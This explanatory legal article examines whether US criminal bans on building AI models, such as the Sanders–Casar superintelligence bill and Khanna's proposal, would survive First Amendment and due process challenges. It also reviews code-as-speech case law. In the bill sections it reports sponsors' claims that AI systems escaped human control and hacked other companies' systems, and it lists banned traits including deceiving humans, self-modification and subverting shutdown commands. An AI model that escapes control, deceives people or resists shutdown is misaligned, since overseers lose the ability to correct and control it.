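# Constitutional Challenges to Penalties for Building Prohibited AI Models in the United States

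## What limits does the Constitution put on a law against building an AI model?

Two parts of the U.S. Constitution matter most for a law that makes it a crime to build an AI model. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In 2026 members of Congress proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would impose prison terms of up to 20 years, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders' office. No court has ruled on a ban on building frontier models (the most capable ones), so any forecast of how such a ban would fare rests on cases about other things.

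### How developers make a model, and what a law can punish

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are computed rather than written by hand. Engineers write source code, in a language such as Python, that specifies the model's design and training procedure. They also collect training data, mostly text and images, and decide what behaviour to reward and which requests the model should refuse. In the training run, computers run the code over the data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can then run the model. The model's output can be a paragraph, a picture or a command to another program.

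People contribute much more to some parts of an AI model than to others. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government could restrict dangerous AI, observes that engineers read, discuss and teach the training code, whereas the weights are instructions to a machine. Three law professors, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), write in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human can read weights, and that leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power to begin to make sense of one medium-sized model. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, instead finds the human contribution in a developer's choices of training data, objectives and guardrails, and counts those choices as protected editorial judgement.

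A law can aim at any of six acts:

- doing research, which means working out new designs or training methods, on paper or in small experiments
- training, perhaps only above a certain size or towards a certain capability
- possessing the weights of a prohibited model, whoever trained it
- releasing the weights so that others can download them
- running the model, for oneself or for customers who reach it through an interface (an API) while the developer keeps the weights
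- publishing the findings or code that would let somebody else build the same thing

Publishing a paper is clearly speech, while keeping a file of weights on a disk looks much more like possessing a forbidden object. A constitutional challenge to a single statute can therefore be more likely to succeed for some acts than for others, and a loosely drafted ban on "developing" a model may cover several acts at once. Mark and Scher expect these differences to matter a lot in practice, and think the government would find it much harder to defend secrecy rules for AI research than a system of approvals for training and release.

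### Which governments the Constitution binds

The First Amendment's text mentions only Congress, but the amendment also applies to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. The National Constitution Center's *Gitlow v. New York* explains this process, which lawyers call incorporation. In that 1925 case, the majority assumed that the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause protects free speech against the states. The University of Baltimore's *Gitlow v. New York* identifies this as the first such passage from a Supreme Court majority. A federal ban on building a model and a state ban would therefore face the same free-speech rules. Due process binds Congress through the Fifth Amendment and the states through the Fourteenth.

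All of these clauses restrain governments only. A company that forbids its own engineers to publish weights does not violate the First Amendment.

Opponents could also argue that Congress has exceeded its power over interstate commerce, that a state law conflicts with federal law, or that an agency has overstepped its authority. Each challenge has its own body of law.

### The order in which a court would take the questions

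Guides to free-speech law start in much the same place. The ACLU's *First Amendment 101* (2026), a guide from the American Civil Liberties Union to analysing legislation, begins with whether the government is regulating speech at all, then turns to what kind of speech it is and on what basis the government regulates it. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), written by the lawyers who advise Congress, follows a similar path and warns that the number and order of the steps can vary. With the due process questions added, a court reviewing a criminal ban on a model would have roughly this list to get through:

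1. Is the act that the law punishes speech?
2. Which test does the law have to pass?
3. Does it pass?
4. Is the offence clear?
5. What must the prosecutor prove about what the accused knew or intended?
6. Does the Constitution allow the penalty?
7. What procedure does the government owe before it stops a project or destroys a model?

If the answer to the first question is no, most of the First Amendment challenge fails. The due process challenge can continue, because the last four questions apply to a ban on anything. Winning on one of those questions may not help much, though, since a developer who wins on procedure may get a hearing and still lose the model.

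### Speech, conduct and labels

Under the First Amendment, speech includes the written and spoken word, photographs, films and video games, as well as the acts of creating and distributing them. It also includes some expressive conduct, meaning acts that convey a message, such as burning a flag at a protest. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court is more likely to protect such an act when the person means to convey a particular message and onlookers would probably understand it. A law that mainly restricts conduct with no message may get no First Amendment review.

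A legislature's choice of words does not determine whether a law regulates speech or conduct. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. Two lower courts described the ban as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, applied the test that is easiest for a state to pass, and refused to block it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, eight to one, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. It held that the ban regulated speech as applied to Chiles, and that calling speech "treatment" does not make it conduct. By the same reasoning, a court would presumably look at what an accused developer actually did, whether Congress called a training run "manufacture" or the developer called it "expression".

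### Three levels of review

Courts test laws at three levels of strictness. The most lenient is rational-basis review, which requires only that a law be reasonably related to a legitimate aim. A court will uphold the law if it can imagine facts that would make the law reasonable. In 2025, a federal appeals court used this test to uphold a state's licensing rules for online auctioneers (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, 2025).

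The same lenient test governs most claims of substantive due process, which concerns whether the government may take away a liberty at all, however fair the procedure. Courts have applied this test to ordinary business regulation since the 1930s. Mark and Scher predict that courts would also apply it to AI, since American history and tradition contain no right to technological innovation. If they are right, a developer who cannot show that building a model is speech has very few arguments against the ban as a whole and would have to challenge its wording, penalties or procedures instead.

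Intermediate scrutiny is harder to pass. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny is the hardest test, and laws rarely pass it. The government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors and struck the ban down.

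Litigation over a Texas law clearly shows how much the choice of level matters, because three courts applied three different tests to it. The law required pornographic websites to check that their visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny. It agreed that protecting children was a compelling aim, but thought the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead, and it issued a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case continues. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the injunction. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for Texas by six votes to three. The filtering software alternative no longer mattered, because intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to choose the least restrictive means.

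The level does not decide everything, though. Justice Kagan, in dissent, wanted strict scrutiny and thought the Texas law might well pass it.

### What decides the level

The limits depend mostly on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) gives two examples involving sign ordinances. The Supreme Court found one town's ordinance content-based because it restricted "political" signs more than "ideological" ones. The Court did not find a city's tighter limits on signs advertising something at another location content-based, even though inspectors had to read each sign to know which rule applied. A neutral-sounding law also counts as content-based if the legislature passed it because it disliked the message.

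The distinction between content-based and content-neutral laws is hard to apply to AI. A ban on training runs above a certain size mentions no subject matter, but a ban on models that can explain how to make a nerve agent is harder to classify, because the banned ability is partly an ability to convey information. An appeals court has treated a ban on tools for breaking copy protection as content-neutral, reasoning that the law targets what the code does. Mark and Scher nonetheless see a real chance that a court would call mandatory safety tests content-based, because the tests examine a model's text.

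The Supreme Court has also not settled on a test for laws that regulate conduct and incidentally burden speech. A training ban is likely to be such a law if training is conduct that only sometimes carries expression. On the same day in 2025, one appeals court upheld the auctioneer rules under rational-basis review, while another applied intermediate scrutiny to an Arkansas-style restriction on doctors who treat and refer minors for gender transition.

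The First Amendment also limits prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens, whereas an ordinary criminal law punishes it afterwards. English governments of the 16th and 17th centuries licensed printers in this way, and the First Amendment's framers had that practice in mind. Courts presume that a prior restraint is invalid, though the government can sometimes overcome the presumption. A rule that developers must get permission before they release a model would be a prior restraint only if releasing a model counts as speech, so a court would still have to decide whether it does.

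### Clear offences, guilty minds and fair procedure

A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for people to assemble on a sidewalk and behave "in a manner annoying to persons passing by". The ordinance set no standard because people differ in what annoys them. Uncertainty about borderline cases is not enough to void a law, and a person whose conduct the law plainly covers usually cannot challenge it as unclear for others. Courts require more clarity when the penalty is criminal or when the law might deter people from lawful speech.

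State of mind is what the accused must have known or intended to be guilty. The possible requirements, from most to least demanding, are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, while strict liability requires no proof of state of mind. An old New York law against selling sexual material to minors punished only "knowing" sales, and it excused a seller who made an honest mistake about a buyer's age after a reasonable attempt to find it out. The requirement matters even more for AI because a training run can produce abilities that nobody planned, so a law that punishes the result regardless of what the developer expected is very different from one that punishes only people who set out to get it.

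Procedural due process governs the steps the government must take before it deprives someone of life, liberty or property. The core requirements are notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A criminal prosecution provides these through the trial. An agency that orders a company to halt a training run or delete model weights has to provide them some other way.

### Attacking the whole law or one use of it

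A facial challenge attacks a law in all or most of its uses, while an as-applied challenge attacks its use against one party. Chiles brought an as-applied challenge. She accepted that Colorado could ban physical techniques such as electric shocks and objected only to the ban's effect on conversation, so her victory left the rest of the law in place. Facial challenges are harder to win because the Supreme Court regards striking down a whole law as a last resort. They sometimes succeed, particularly when a law restricts a great deal of protected speech along with its proper targets. In 2010 the Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty because, as written, it also covered hunting videos.

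This affects who would make the best challenger to an AI ban. A university group that wants to publish its training code has a stronger free-speech claim than a company charged with secretly training a prohibited model, but if the group wins an as-applied challenge, the company may gain nothing. The group also would not have to wait for an arrest. Chiles sued before Colorado had acted against her, and the courts let her proceed because she faced a credible threat of enforcement that the state had declined to disavow.

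## Which laws and bills would punish people for building AI models?

As of December 2026, no federal law makes it a crime to build an AI model that is too capable. Members of Congress proposed such laws in 2026, and state legislators have tried to punish people who build AI for particular harmful uses. These measures differ in the act they punish, what makes a model illegal, and what the builder must have known, so a constitutional objection that is strong against one can be weak against another.

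### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The broadest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, ban systems with traits that could lead to it, pause work on other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce the rules.

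The sponsors justify the ban on safety grounds. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, they say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently acknowledged cases of their AI escaping human control and hacking into other companies' systems. They also say that all three companies had promised to stop or pause if the technology outpaced their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. These reasons would help the government argue that the law is not content-based, since they concern what AI systems do to people and computers.

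The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar first published a summary that covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that only equalled people at most tasks would have met the first definition but would probably not meet the second.

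A system can also qualify as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it compares with people on ordinary tasks. The summary's example was overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government.

The bill would also ban many systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Its text lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and calls each one a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". A system that displays even one is illegal, as an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason explained in November 2026. The list includes these abilities:

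- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- giving "uplift", or substantial help, to someone designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The last three come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sixth trait is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, since the sponsors listed it in their announcement as one of the dangerous abilities the bill would ban.

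Some of these traits would probably be harder to ban under the First Amendment than others. A developer could argue that the provisions on weapons uplift and deception single out models for what they communicate, whereas hacking and self-modification look much more like conduct. The list may also apply to products already on the market. When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier labs have already developed.

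#### What people could no longer do

The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of the listed traits. "Develop" covers training and perhaps some of the research that precedes it. "Possess" seems to cover anyone who keeps a copy of the weights, including a hobbyist who downloaded publicly released ones. "Fund" covers investors who have never seen the model. "Deploy" includes internal use, so a company would break the law even if only its own engineers used the model.

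"Publish" is not one of the four verbs in this bill, so a researcher who describes a training method in a paper faces less risk under it than under a secrecy rule. A prosecutor might still argue that someone who posts working training code has helped to develop whatever others build with it.

#### The pause and the new department

The pause applies to a different group of systems, advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, Stan reports. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the pause would stop nearly all work on new frontier models, whatever their abilities. It would begin immediately and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

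After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Labs would also have to give the head of the department complete access to their data centres and computer systems, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

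The department's secretary could decide what counts as "advanced" and move the threshold as the technology changes. A training run could therefore need a charter by the time a company was ready to start it, even if it needed none when the company planned it. The department would also remove dangerous capabilities from frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

#### State of mind and penalties

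An individual who violates the bans or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Roughly speaking, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway, so an engineer who suspected that a training run might produce a banned trait could be guilty without wanting that result. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill also covers people who attempt to violate the bans or get around them.

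Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forced dissolution. Wilkins also reports a ten-year ban on individual employees working in the industry, and describes the 20-year terms as meant for the worst offenders.

#### Prospects in Congress

The bill faced "long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress" when it came out, according to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. President Trump, who could veto it, had resisted calls for more oversight. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Some safety advocates were more reserved. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but preferred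 "a more measured approach".

Democrats won the November midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for the new Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI on its first day. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs and could change the wording.

### Narrower bans on self-improving AI

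In an interview that the podcast *Machine Gods* released on 11 November 2026, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. A few days earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

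When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. That bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so someone would still have to write a definition. The closest existing wording is the trait about automating AI research, which describes what a model can do. A drafter could instead forbid companies to use AI to develop its successors. A company that owns a model capable of AI research, but uses it only to answer customers' questions, would violate a ban based on capability but not a ban based on use. A ban based on use would also look more like an ordinary rule about how a business operates, which could weaken a company's free-speech argument against it.

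A plan from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, falls between the two. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes his Human Control Over AI Act, relying on CNBC's report of a summary Khanna gave it in September 2026. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Unlike the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, this ban would last only until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license both training and deployment, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab.

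Khanna's criminal penalties are for specific acts. An employee who disables safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems could face prosecution, and so could anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. A court could easily treat disabling a kill switch as conduct rather than speech. The summary also includes a "crime against humanity" for deploying an AI model that destroys civilian populations, but that penalty would apply only after the deaths, when a trial might no longer be possible.

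### Testing before release, and research with China

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, is milder. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause, but would not ban the training of any model. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but no prison term.

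This bill treats superintelligence as something for the government to investigate. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a guide to the bill, the programme must assess systems that could match or exceed human cognition across most domains, operate on their own for long periods and perhaps modify themselves to escape human control. The government would also have to plan longer-term regulation, including proposals to monitor hardware and cloud computing continuously. By mid-2026 the Senate had not debated the bill on the floor.

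A company that released a model and refused to cooperate for a year would owe at least $365 million in fines. But a developer could avoid the fines by submitting to the tests, which makes this a much easier law to obey than a ban on models with a certain ability. The main free-speech argument against it would probably concern the forced disclosure of code and weights.

Hawley had already proposed prison for some AI work in January 2025, with the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, S. 321. He introduced it days after a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled American technology investors. The bill would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, and would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with certain Chinese organisations. Illegal trade would carry the penalties of the export-control statute, which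 run to 20 years in prison for a willful violation. The bill's fines run to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies.

S. 321 would make AI work illegal based on the country or partner involved. It could punish work on a small, harmless model, but it would not stop an American company from building an extremely dangerous one domestically. The bill also raises a different free-speech problem, because its research ban would stop scientists from working with particular colleagues, and scientific collaboration consists largely of talking and writing.

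### State laws and bills

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also prohibits developing AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group.

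The Texas law applies regardless of computing power or general ability. A developer whose chatbot accidentally encourages a suicide has not broken this rule, because the state must show that the developer intended that result. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the developer notice and 60 days to fix the problem. The penalties are civil, with a maximum of $200,000 for each violation that the developer cannot fix, plus up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

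State senator Becky Massey introduced Tennessee's SB 1493 for the 2026 session. In its original form, the bill would have made it a crime to "knowingly train" AI to encourage suicide or murder, provide emotional support through open-ended conversations, act as a companion, or simulate a human being in appearance or voice, among other things. Each offence would have been a Class A felony, the category in which Tennessee places second-degree murder, and carried 15 to 60 years in prison. That maximum is three times the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

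The Tennessee text is unusually vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. It bans models that provide emotional support but allows those that provide technical support, a distinction based on what the conversation is about. Its knowledge requirement protects a developer who did not realise what the training would teach, but not one who did and saw nothing wrong with it.

In 2024, California nearly enacted a law on dangerous models of every kind. The legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could be fully shut down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a violation led to harm or an imminent threat, the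 attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The Sanders–Casar bill addresses part of that objection because its list of traits applies to models of any size. However, a developer can count operations before a training run begins but may not learn that a model has a listed trait until the run is over.

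| Text | Act punished | Trigger | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system; advanced development during the pause or without a charter | Capability for the bans; computing power (10^25 operations) for the pause | Recklessness is enough | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company; ten-year ban from the industry | Pending; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
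| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Building self-improving models; disabling safeguards; deploying an unauthorised system | Capability; lack of a licence | Knowledge, for unauthorised deployment | Criminal penalties for staff | Announced in September 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Refusing to take part in testing; deploying without complying | Computing power (more than 10^26 operations) | None stated | Fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit | Pending; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
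| Decoupling from China bill (S. 321) | AI trade and research with China | Country or partner involved | Willfulness, for prison | 20 years in prison; fines of up to $100 million for companies | Pending; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| Tennessee SB 1493, as introduced | Training AI to act as a companion, encourage suicide and so on | Purpose and output | Knowledge | 60 years in prison | Introduced for the 2026 session |
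| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developing or deploying AI for listed harms | Purpose | Intent | Civil penalty of $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Training or releasing a large model without the required safeguards | Computing power (more than 10^26 operations) and cost | Failure to take reasonable care, for critical harms | Civil penalty of 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |

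## Are the code and weights of a model protected speech?

Lawyers who discuss bans on AI models usually start from cases about ordinary computer code. Judges have asked since the 1990s whether a program counts as speech, and they still disagree about how to decide. In the latest appellate ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause rejected the popular slogan "code is speech", which conflates coverage with protection. She distinguished coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to an act at all, from protection, which is whether it stops the government from restricting that act. The author of a covered program can still lose, as several did in these cases.

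### Encryption software

The early cases were about encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. In the 1990s the U.S. government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it.

In 1994, the engineer Philip Karn tested this rule by asking the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department allowed the book to be exported freely because it was in the public domain, but classed a computer disk holding source code from the book as a "defense article". The U.S. State Department (1995) confirmed that decision on appeal, and Karn sued. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey assumed without deciding that source code is speech, but upheld the rule because it was aimed at what the disk could do rather than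 at any idea on it. The ruling has little authority today because trial court decisions do not bind other courts, and an appeals court sent this case back in 1997, after the government had changed its policy.

Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit was more successful, but only for a few months. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he invented an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, in less than four printed pages of source code, and in English instructions that restated the code almost word for word. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. After he sued, it stopped claiming authority over the paper but kept restricting the code and the instructions.

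The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher relied on sworn statements from cryptographers and programmers that they use source code to express their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, which she compared to mathematicians' use of equations. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without communicating anything to a person. Fletcher answered that programmers write source code for human readers, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it into object code. She also refused to accept that "even one drop of direct functionality" could cancel the protection of speech, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and the government could then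 claim power over ordinary talk.

She held only that officials with unlimited discretion could not demand a licence for this kind of scientific expression, and wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She offered no view on object code because the court had no evidence that people use it to communicate. Judge Nelson, dissenting, saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. He wrote that most people who want the code want to hide their messages and have no interest in discussing the code.

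The opinion in Bernstein's favor in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* binds no court, although lawyers often cite it as settled law. In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger's case produced a broader ruling that is still in force. Junger taught computer law in Ohio and wanted to post his encryption programs on his website. He also worried that the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to his class, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. As with Karn, the government let his textbook out without a licence but restricted his programs. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas in it, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. The court did not ask how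 often people use encryption code in this way. It said a judge should consider the code's function later, when testing the law under intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules would pass.

### Trading signals, DVDs and printable guns

*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program that told users when to buy and sell currency futures. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading, wanted the seller to register as a trading adviser, and the seller objected on free-speech grounds. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected the objection. Although users could read the program's signals, the company had marketed it to people who would follow them automatically, without thinking about them.

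The same court built on that idea a year later in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Film studios had sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting the source code and object code of a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court said that whether code is speech depends on whom the programmer is addressing. Commands to a computer are never speech. A program for an ordinary user may or may not be, and a click of the mouse does not turn a machine's operation into communication. Code that one programmer sends to another is speech, because the reader can learn from it. In a passage reprinted by Digital Law Online, the court compared programmers with musicians, who could hardly exchange ideas if the law protected descriptions of scores but not the notes. Corley still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law the studios had sued under because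 it targeted the program's capacity to decrypt a disc, which is not speech.

The D.C. Circuit considered the same copyright statute in *Green v. Justice Department*. Matthew Green, a security researcher, and Andrew Huang, an engineer, wanted to publish code for getting around digital locks. The court refused to suspend the law in 2022, and in 2024 it rejected their facial challenge. In its 2022 opinion, the court described writing and sharing code as protected speech and added that every appeals court to consider the matter agreed. The opinion is weaker support for developers than it sounds, because the government had conceded the point and the court did not have to decide it.

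The Defense Distributed cases are the closest analogy to a criminal ban on releasing a model. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, sued the State Department in 2015 for stopping publication. The government settled in 2018, before any court had weighed how expressive or functional the files are, as NOVA's *Is Code Free Speech?* notes. New Jersey then made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts, and Defense Distributed sued again.

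The Third Circuit ruled unanimously for New Jersey on 12 February 2026. Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that courts cannot assume coverage, because code always does something as well. Anyone who claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. To decide, a court looks at:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
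- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- the purpose of the code
- what, if anything, it communicates

Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent gets no First Amendment coverage. Krause thought the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to music failed because a program can carry out a task simply by existing, while a musical score cannot. She borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's joke that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so.

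She left open the possibility that gun files are speech. The company's complaint listed file types and asserted that the files had scientific, artistic and political value, without explaining what each one contained or how people used it. The company declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those facts. A better-documented complaint might have survived, which matters for AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as good news for technology companies because it confirms that the First Amendment can protect their code. The benefit seems modest, though, if a company must show that its code is protected before the government has to justify the law.

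### Which rule would govern an AI case

All of these courts distinguish between what people tell each other through code and what the code makes a machine do, but they disagree about when the distinction matters. In the Sixth Circuit, publishing source code is covered by the First Amendment from the start, and the government must then defend its law. In the Third Circuit, a judge can dismiss the claim before the government has to do so.

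Defense Distributed's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to settle this. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) describes a direct conflict between the two circuits and reports that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's factors two weeks after the ruling. New Jersey filed its brief against the petition on 25 November, and the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on the petition in early December. If the Court takes the case, its answer will bind every judge who hears a challenge to an AI law.

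Until then, the answer depends heavily on which federal circuit hears the case. Tennessee is in the Sixth Circuit, so federal judges there would have to apply *Junger* to a law like SB 1493, the bill against training companion chatbots. That would help someone who publishes source code, but *Junger* does not address weights. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no binding appellate ruling on code as speech, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion. A developer there would have to persuade the judge that Fletcher's reasoning in that opinion was right.

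Challengers have also fared poorly in court. Karn, Vartuli, Corley, Green and Defense Distributed all lost, Junger won a remand, and Bernstein won an opinion that is no longer precedent. Even if a court held that a model is speech, it could still uphold the ban.

### Do weights only instruct machines?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use weights to instruct machines, not to express ideas to each other. He sees a spectrum between speech and conduct, with no clear dividing line, and asks how closely sharing a file resembles normal communication. He thinks sharing a list of billions of numbers falls comfortably on the conduct side.

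Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, call weights "predominantly functional" and classify sharing them as conduct. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable operational assets that someone might steal or misuse. This is weak evidence against First Amendment protection, since unpublished films are also valuable and can be stolen, yet they are protected speech.

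Mark and Scher would extend First Amendment protection to the algorithms for training a model and for inference (running the finished model), but not to the weights. They compare a model to a skyscraper, where the plans for the lift shafts and foundations communicate ideas between engineers, but the First Amendment does not protect the shafts themselves. They add that courts may give a company's proprietary algorithms less protection than an academic's, because Bernstein's case was partly about academic freedom.

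Their comparison of weights with object code is weaker. Fletcher left open whether object code is protected, for lack of evidence, although Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it and Rozenshtein says that courts have avoided doing so. The Second Circuit in *Corley* treated object code as speech when one programmer sends it to another. So if weights are like object code, a developer in New York could have an argument for protecting some exchanges of them.

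#### The case that models are made of speech

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia Law School, reaches nearly the opposite result. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) classes the inference algorithms as instructions, which courts usually protect less, and the weights as data. The weights encode a huge body of human writing. People choose what goes into that body and how much influence each part has, and the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis reasons that a model built by selecting speech in this way deserves no less protection than the speech and the selection themselves. He therefore wants strict scrutiny for any law that targets the size, development or release of language models. He doesn't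 extend this to models trained on protein structures or Go moves, which he would treat like other scientific data.

His best example is a model trained only on transcripts from Fox News, which would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. A law that banned one and allowed the other would be blatant censorship. China already audits models for their political views, and developers there remove unwelcome material from the training data. But this example shows only that the government may not punish developers for the viewpoint they choose. A ban on models that can hack into computers or subvert a shutdown command would apply equally to both models, just as fire regulations apply to all newspapers, whatever their politics.

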